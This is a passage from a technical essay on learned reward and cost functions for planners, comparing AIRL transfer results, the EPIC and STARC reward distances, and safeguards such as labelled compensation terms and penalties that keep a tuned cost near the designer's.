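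The effect is not universal, since longer training did not noticeably harm new agents in a smaller grid with a single goal. All the true rewards tested were also simple. But a planner can fail in the same way. A better solver or a longer horizon makes it consider plans that the earlier planner never reached, and the tuned cost may have been wrong about those plans all along.

### Rewards meant to survive new dynamics

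Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, is the best-known attempt to learn a reward that passes such tests. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks against each other. A policy tries to behave like the expert, and a discriminator tries to tell the two apart using a score of the form

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s).$$

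The last two terms account for potential-based shaping, so that $g$, which depends only on the state, can represent the reward itself. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. The learned reward therefore gives the right behaviour under any dynamics.

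They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to run forwards. After learning the reward, they shrank and disabled its two front legs and used the reward to train a new policy. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. So the learned reward transferred, but the ant performed well below what was possible. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, they report that only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal.

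Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) later qualified this success in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where they trained new agents on AIRL rewards in the same kind of maze.

| Reward used for training | Agent trained with the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
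| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents that AIRL trained along with its rewards did well, but new agents trained on those rewards failed even when the environment had not changed. Using a state-only reward was not enough to prevent this.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace some failures to the learning algorithm inside AIRL. Soft actor-critic, a popular choice, gives the policy a bonus for acting unpredictably. They show that this bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the policy, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment. When they used PPO to learn the reward and soft actor-critic only to train the new agent, the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in all five transfer tasks. They also give a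 three-state counterexample to the original condition on the environment and replace that condition with one on the rank of a matrix, as does *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to the paper, engineers can't check the new condition directly when they don't know the dynamics, but most real environments probably meet it.

### Measuring the distance between two costs

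Retraining takes a lot of computing, and a failure may come from the new agent instead of the reward. If the designer's cost is available in writing, engineers can compare the two costs directly. Comparing their weights would be misleading, because scaling and shaping can change every weight without changing the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It adjusts each cost to remove any shaping:

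$$\bar c(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma\,c(s',A,S')-c(s,A,S')-\gamma\,c(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted costs over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for costs that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

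Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states A, B, C and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. As an invented example, suppose the states are depots, and a van can drive from any depot to any other or stay where it is. Ending a step at A, B or C costs 0, 1 or 2 by the designer's cost, and 0, 2 or 1 by the learned cost. If all depots and moves are equally likely in the random draws, the adjustment subtracts the average, which leaves $(-1,0,1)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. The correlation is $\tfrac12$ and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\tfrac12)/2}=0.5$. The van drives to A under either cost, so the difference would not be visible until A closed. Doubling the learned cost leaves the distance at 0.5, as does adding 10 for leaving B and subtracting $10\gamma$ for arriving there.

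Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore charges moved between chance outcomes. One version replaces each cost by

$$\mathbb E_{S'}\big[c(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma\,V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ now follows the real dynamics and $V$ is the total cost under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two results are. In the depot example $V$ is the same everywhere, so the adjusted costs are the same as before, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the distance is again 0.5. The two measures part ways over an action that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. STARC treats costs of 1 and 1 as equivalent to costs of 11 and −9, because the average is the same, while EPIC generally counts them as different.

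Whether STARC or EPIC is more useful depends on whether the dynamics might change. A STARC distance of zero means that the two costs rank all policies identically under the dynamics used in the calculation. That is close to faithfulness, except that faithfulness concerns single runs and STARC concerns averages. EPIC does not use the dynamics, so it can reveal disagreements that would appear only under new ones. For example, a rotated cost includes the model's predicted next state, so its STARC distance from the original cost is zero when calculated with that model. Its EPIC distance is generally not zero, and the two costs would indeed lead to different driving if the steering changed.

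Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible results. EPIC lacks this guarantee. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 and EPIC's was 0.778. Estimates are much less reliable in continuous settings. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance was 0. The method still ranked the other rewards in the expected order, so it is better suited to comparing candidates than to certifying a single reward.

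Both distances also depend on where engineers sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a false peak in a remote part of the maze. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on steps sampled from an expert's runs and 0.017 on steps from random movement. It rose to 0.40 only with a mixture of the two, which reached the peak often enough. New agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as with the AIRL rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that sampling more widely makes EPIC evaluate learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where only a few steps are available.

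When nobody has written down the designer's cost, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods learn, since agreement is some evidence that the rewards are right. This evidence is weaker if the methods share an assumption. For example, ten methods that all assume a driver plans 30 seconds ahead could learn the same inflated cost of changing lanes.

### Safeguards and what each one leaves uncorrected

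Tests can detect when a learned cost has lost its intended meaning, and engineers can also set up training to make that loss less likely. Six safeguards are available, but none protects the operative sense, which depends on the solver.

| Safeguard | Sense it protects | Fault it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model only to observed motion | Readable, because predictions refer to real events | A wrong cost, or motion the model cannot represent |
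| Fix the known costs and add a separate tuning term | Readable, for the fixed part | The planner minimises the sum, which may be unfaithful |
| Put long-term effects in the terminal cost | Faithful, for the stage cost | Faults in the search or the model |
| Penalise distance from the designer's cost | Faithful, to a chosen degree | Whatever the tuning would have offset |
| Train in several environments | Transferable, over similar environments | Any limit the planner has in all of them |
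| Restrict the form of the cost | Readable, and transferable if the form is right | Preferences the form cannot express |

If the model is fitted separately, the outer loss never adjusts it. The relaxed driver's preference could not then have ended up in the steering model, because $0.53s+a$ predicts the vehicle's motion badly. One drawback is that, as Mallick and colleagues point out, refitting a plant's model takes varied measurements, and collecting them may require disturbing or even halting the plant. Predictions can also get worse without control getting worse, so a team that refits after every drop in accuracy will do much of this work unnecessarily. Nor does an accurate model guarantee good decisions, as shown by the battery example, where predicting averages was not enough.

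A terminal cost can make up for a short horizon without changing the stage cost, which sets the penalties for each step. But performance suffers if the terminal cost is inaccurate or the planner has other faults. In Jain and colleagues' first driving scenario, a learned terminal cost helped less than tuning the stage cost did. Engineers also have to retrain the terminal cost whenever they edit the stage cost.

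The heating controller of Mallick and colleagues separates fixed and tuned parts explicitly. In simplified notation, it minimises

$$L(\text{plan})+\hat L(\text{plan};\hat\theta),\qquad \hat L(\text{plan};0)=0,$$

where $L$ is the price of the energy used and training may change only $\hat\theta$. The added part contains linear and quadratic penalties on temperatures, water flows and power. It also has a penalty on the last planned temperatures, through which the controller can learn to keep some heat stored in the pipes. Similar margins, also zero at the start, tighten the limits on flow and temperature. An engineer can read every learned change in one place and remove them all by setting $\hat\theta$ to zero.

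In the steering example, the cost $0.12s^2-0.8sa+2a^2$ suggests that its designers hardly cared about the lane centre. Writing the same cost as $s^2+2a^2$ plus a tuning term of $-0.88s^2-0.8sa$ shows what the designers wanted and how far training has departed from it. The planner behaves the same either way, so the separation makes the cost easier to read but no closer to the designers' intent. It also makes training less flexible, because training can use only the kinds of term that engineers thought to include.

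### The price of staying close

Engineers can limit how far training moves the cost from the designer's original by adding a penalty to the outer loss. Suppose the steering planner has the faulty model $1.2s+a$ and the cost $ws^2+2a^2$, the vehicle starts one metre off-centre, and training may change only $w$, which the designer set to 1. If the outer loss is only the real total cost, training lowers $w$ to 0.23. If engineers add the penalty $0.27(w-1)^2$, training lowers $w$ only to about 0.6.

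| Weight $w$ | Real total with the faulty model | Real total after engineers correct the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (designer's cost) | $2.15s^2$ | $2.00s^2$ |
| 0.6 (tuned with a penalty) | $2.06s^2$ | $2.04s^2$ |
| 0.23 (tuned freely) | $2.00s^2$ | $2.37s^2$ |

The penalised cost achieves more than half of the available improvement and does little harm after the upgrade. The right penalty strength depends on how soon engineers expect to fix the model, which no training algorithm can determine.

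A difference in weights works as a penalty because both costs have the same form and scale. If they didn't, a distance like EPIC would be a better choice, since it would let training rescale or shape the cost without penalty. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) already uses EPIC inside a training loss, but to control the distances among learned rewards rather than to keep a planner's cost near its designer's. Because EPIC compares costs only on samples, the cost could still drift freely wherever the samples don't reach.

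### More environments, or fewer possible costs

When the designer's cost exists only in people's heads, engineers cannot measure how far the learned cost is from it. They can instead collect demonstrations in several environments. The variety matters because Skalse and Abate proved that a reward that perfectly fits behaviour in one environment can lie at the greatest possible STARC distance from the true reward if the dynamics or the discount factor change at all. Their proof for the dynamics relies on shifting cost between the possible outcomes of an action, which is impossible when the cost depends only on the current state and action. Their result for the discount factor needs only reward shaping, so it applies to most planners.

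Cao and colleagues proved that two suitable environments identify the cost, assuming perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that identification can fail badly with finite data. Their example has two states, and the expert wants to be in state 1. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a very slight effect in the other. This pair meets the formal condition for identifying the reward. But the expert acts almost at random in both environments because its choices hardly matter, so the reverse of the true reward explains its behaviour almost as well. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent with the reversed reward leaves state 1 whenever it can.

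Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. If the environments differ enough, and the learned reward explains the experts' behavior in both well enough, the reward will transfer to any dynamics. Learning from a single environment guarantees transfer only to small changes in dynamics. For a car, this suggests that recordings from ice and dry tarmac are more useful than recordings from two similar dry roads, provided the driver wants the same thing on both surfaces.

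Tuning a cost in varied environments removes only the corrections that differ between them. A planner with a one-second horizon has the same short horizon on ice and on tarmac, so tuning in both places may produce a correction for it that works in both. Such a correction makes the cost more dependable with this planner, but no more faithful to the designer's goal.

Restricting the form of the cost takes less data, but it requires engineers to know the right form. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with one that could not, probably because the task's true reward includes a penalty for strong actions, which a state-only reward cannot express. The steering vehicle has the same problem, since no cost on position alone explains a driver who removes half of the error at each step. Milder restrictions reduce performance less but also prevent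 less. For example, requiring every weight to be positive would still allow the weight of 0.23.

### When to prefer a labelled compensation

Insisting on a faithful cost sacrifices a lot of performance when the planner has a serious fault that engineers can't repair. The bird that couldn't see its food, for example, caught almost nothing with the designer's reward. Recent gains from tuning are smaller. In 2026, a simulated humanoid recovered faster from pushes, but part of that gain may have come from changes to its model. Where the planner's main weakness is a short planning horizon, a learned terminal cost may be enough, as it was for Banker and colleagues' chemical reactor in 2025.

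In the heating network, the tuning term was enough for the two small faults, such as water one degree too cool, but not for the large change in heat demand. Mallick and colleagues say that this kind of tuning generally works only when the controller needs a minor change. They did not try refitting the model for the two small faults, so the experiment can't show whether a new model would have performed better. But refitting would have required more data and caused more disruption than tuning, even to correct a one-degree error.

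Keeping a cost term and labelling it as compensation is therefore the better choice when the fault is known and small, a repair would be slow or difficult, and someone will remove the term after the repair. It is a poor choice for Jain and colleagues' collision penalty, because a repair may be easy and the term could do serious harm in other traffic.

The label shows where a change is, but it doesn't guarantee that the change compensates for a model error. With the faulty model, training to reduce the designer's cost adds a term of $-0.77s^2$ to the steering planner. With a correct model, training to imitate the relaxed driver adds $-0.9s^2$. Both terms would appear in the same place under the same name, and either could suggest that the lane centre matters less than the designers thought. To tell them apart, engineers still have to set each term to zero and see whether the designer's cost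 on real runs rises or falls.
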